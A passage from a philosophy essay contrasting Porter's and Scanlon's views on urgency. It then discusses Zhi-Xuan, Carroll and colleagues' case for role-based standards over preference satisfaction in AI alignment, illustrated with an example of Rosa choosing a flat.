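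Porter objects that Scanlon uses "urgent" and "important" interchangeably, and so can't explain what is wrong with doing the right thing too slowly. Porter gives the example of a doctor who thinks a drug would stop a patient's nerve damage from getting worse. A test to confirm this takes a day, and the drug needs another four to ten days to work, while every day of delay makes more of the damage permanent. On Porter's account, urgent considerations require us to stop deliberating and commit ourselves. If the woman with the abusive partner phones because he is breaking down the bathroom door, her friend should call the police instead of wondering whether she really values the relationship.

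### Standards for the job

AI systems can also act on people's behalf. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI assistant should meet standards suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. They reject the usual view that AI systems should satisfy their users' preferences.

Part of their argument is that, as Gabriel also says, very different preferences can fit the same behaviour. Researchers often assume that the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is how much utility she expects from the option and β is how reliably she picks the better one. Suppose Rosa is asked on different days and chooses the cheap flat three times out of four. Then β multiplied by the difference in utility between the flats must be about 1.1. β could be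 1 and the difference 1.1, or β could be 0.1 and the difference 11, so Rosa may have a mild preference and choose carefully, or a strong one and choose carelessly. Her choices even fit a β of −1, which would mean that she prefers the expensive flat and tends to choose the one she likes less. Nobody would believe that of Rosa, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the data can't rule it out, even if we favour simpler explanations.

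They also doubt that a single number for each option can represent what people value. Rosa may think that neither flat is better, and still think so when the landlord takes £5 off the rent of one of them. If she had valued the flats equally, the £5 would have decided it. People also construct their preferences from their reasons and values, so what they prefer can change over time and between contexts. If Rosa ranks the flats one way on Monday and the other way on Thursday, telling a machine to satisfy her preferences doesn't tell it which flat to rent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present this as a research agenda rather than a decisive argument for any one thesis.

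Suppose an AI assistant, rather than Rosa's brother, had her bank card and diary. A sensible standard for that role might require the assistant to tell her about the bus journey, get her agreement before signing a lease, and never ask for that agreement on a bad day. It might also forbid the assistant from trying to change her tastes to make her easier to satisfy. These rules would apply whatever the assistant had inferred about her preferences, and they would prevent several of the mistakes her brother could make.

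They wouldn't tell the assistant which flat to recommend, though. A good assistant presumably recommends the flat that best serves what matters to the person it is helping, so it still has to know whether that means her desires, her preferences or her values. The standard works better as a limit on what the assistant may do than as its target. It also matters who agrees to the standard. People who have never met Rosa might decide that assistants must not buy anyone cigarettes, and she would then have to live with their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour methods based on agreement over adding up everyone's preferences, partly to respect individuals. Such methods make a majority less likely to impose its tastes on her, but people who disagree deeply may be able to agree only on something vague.

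Rosa and her brother have less to negotiate because they only need rules for the two of them. On a good day, they could agree that he will handle the shopping and the bills, ask her about anything that affects her daughter, and, on bad days, offer her a nicotine patch before he buys any cigarettes. If she begs for a cigarette on a later bad day and he brings her a patch, he will be doing what she told him to do, even though it goes against what she wants at that moment.
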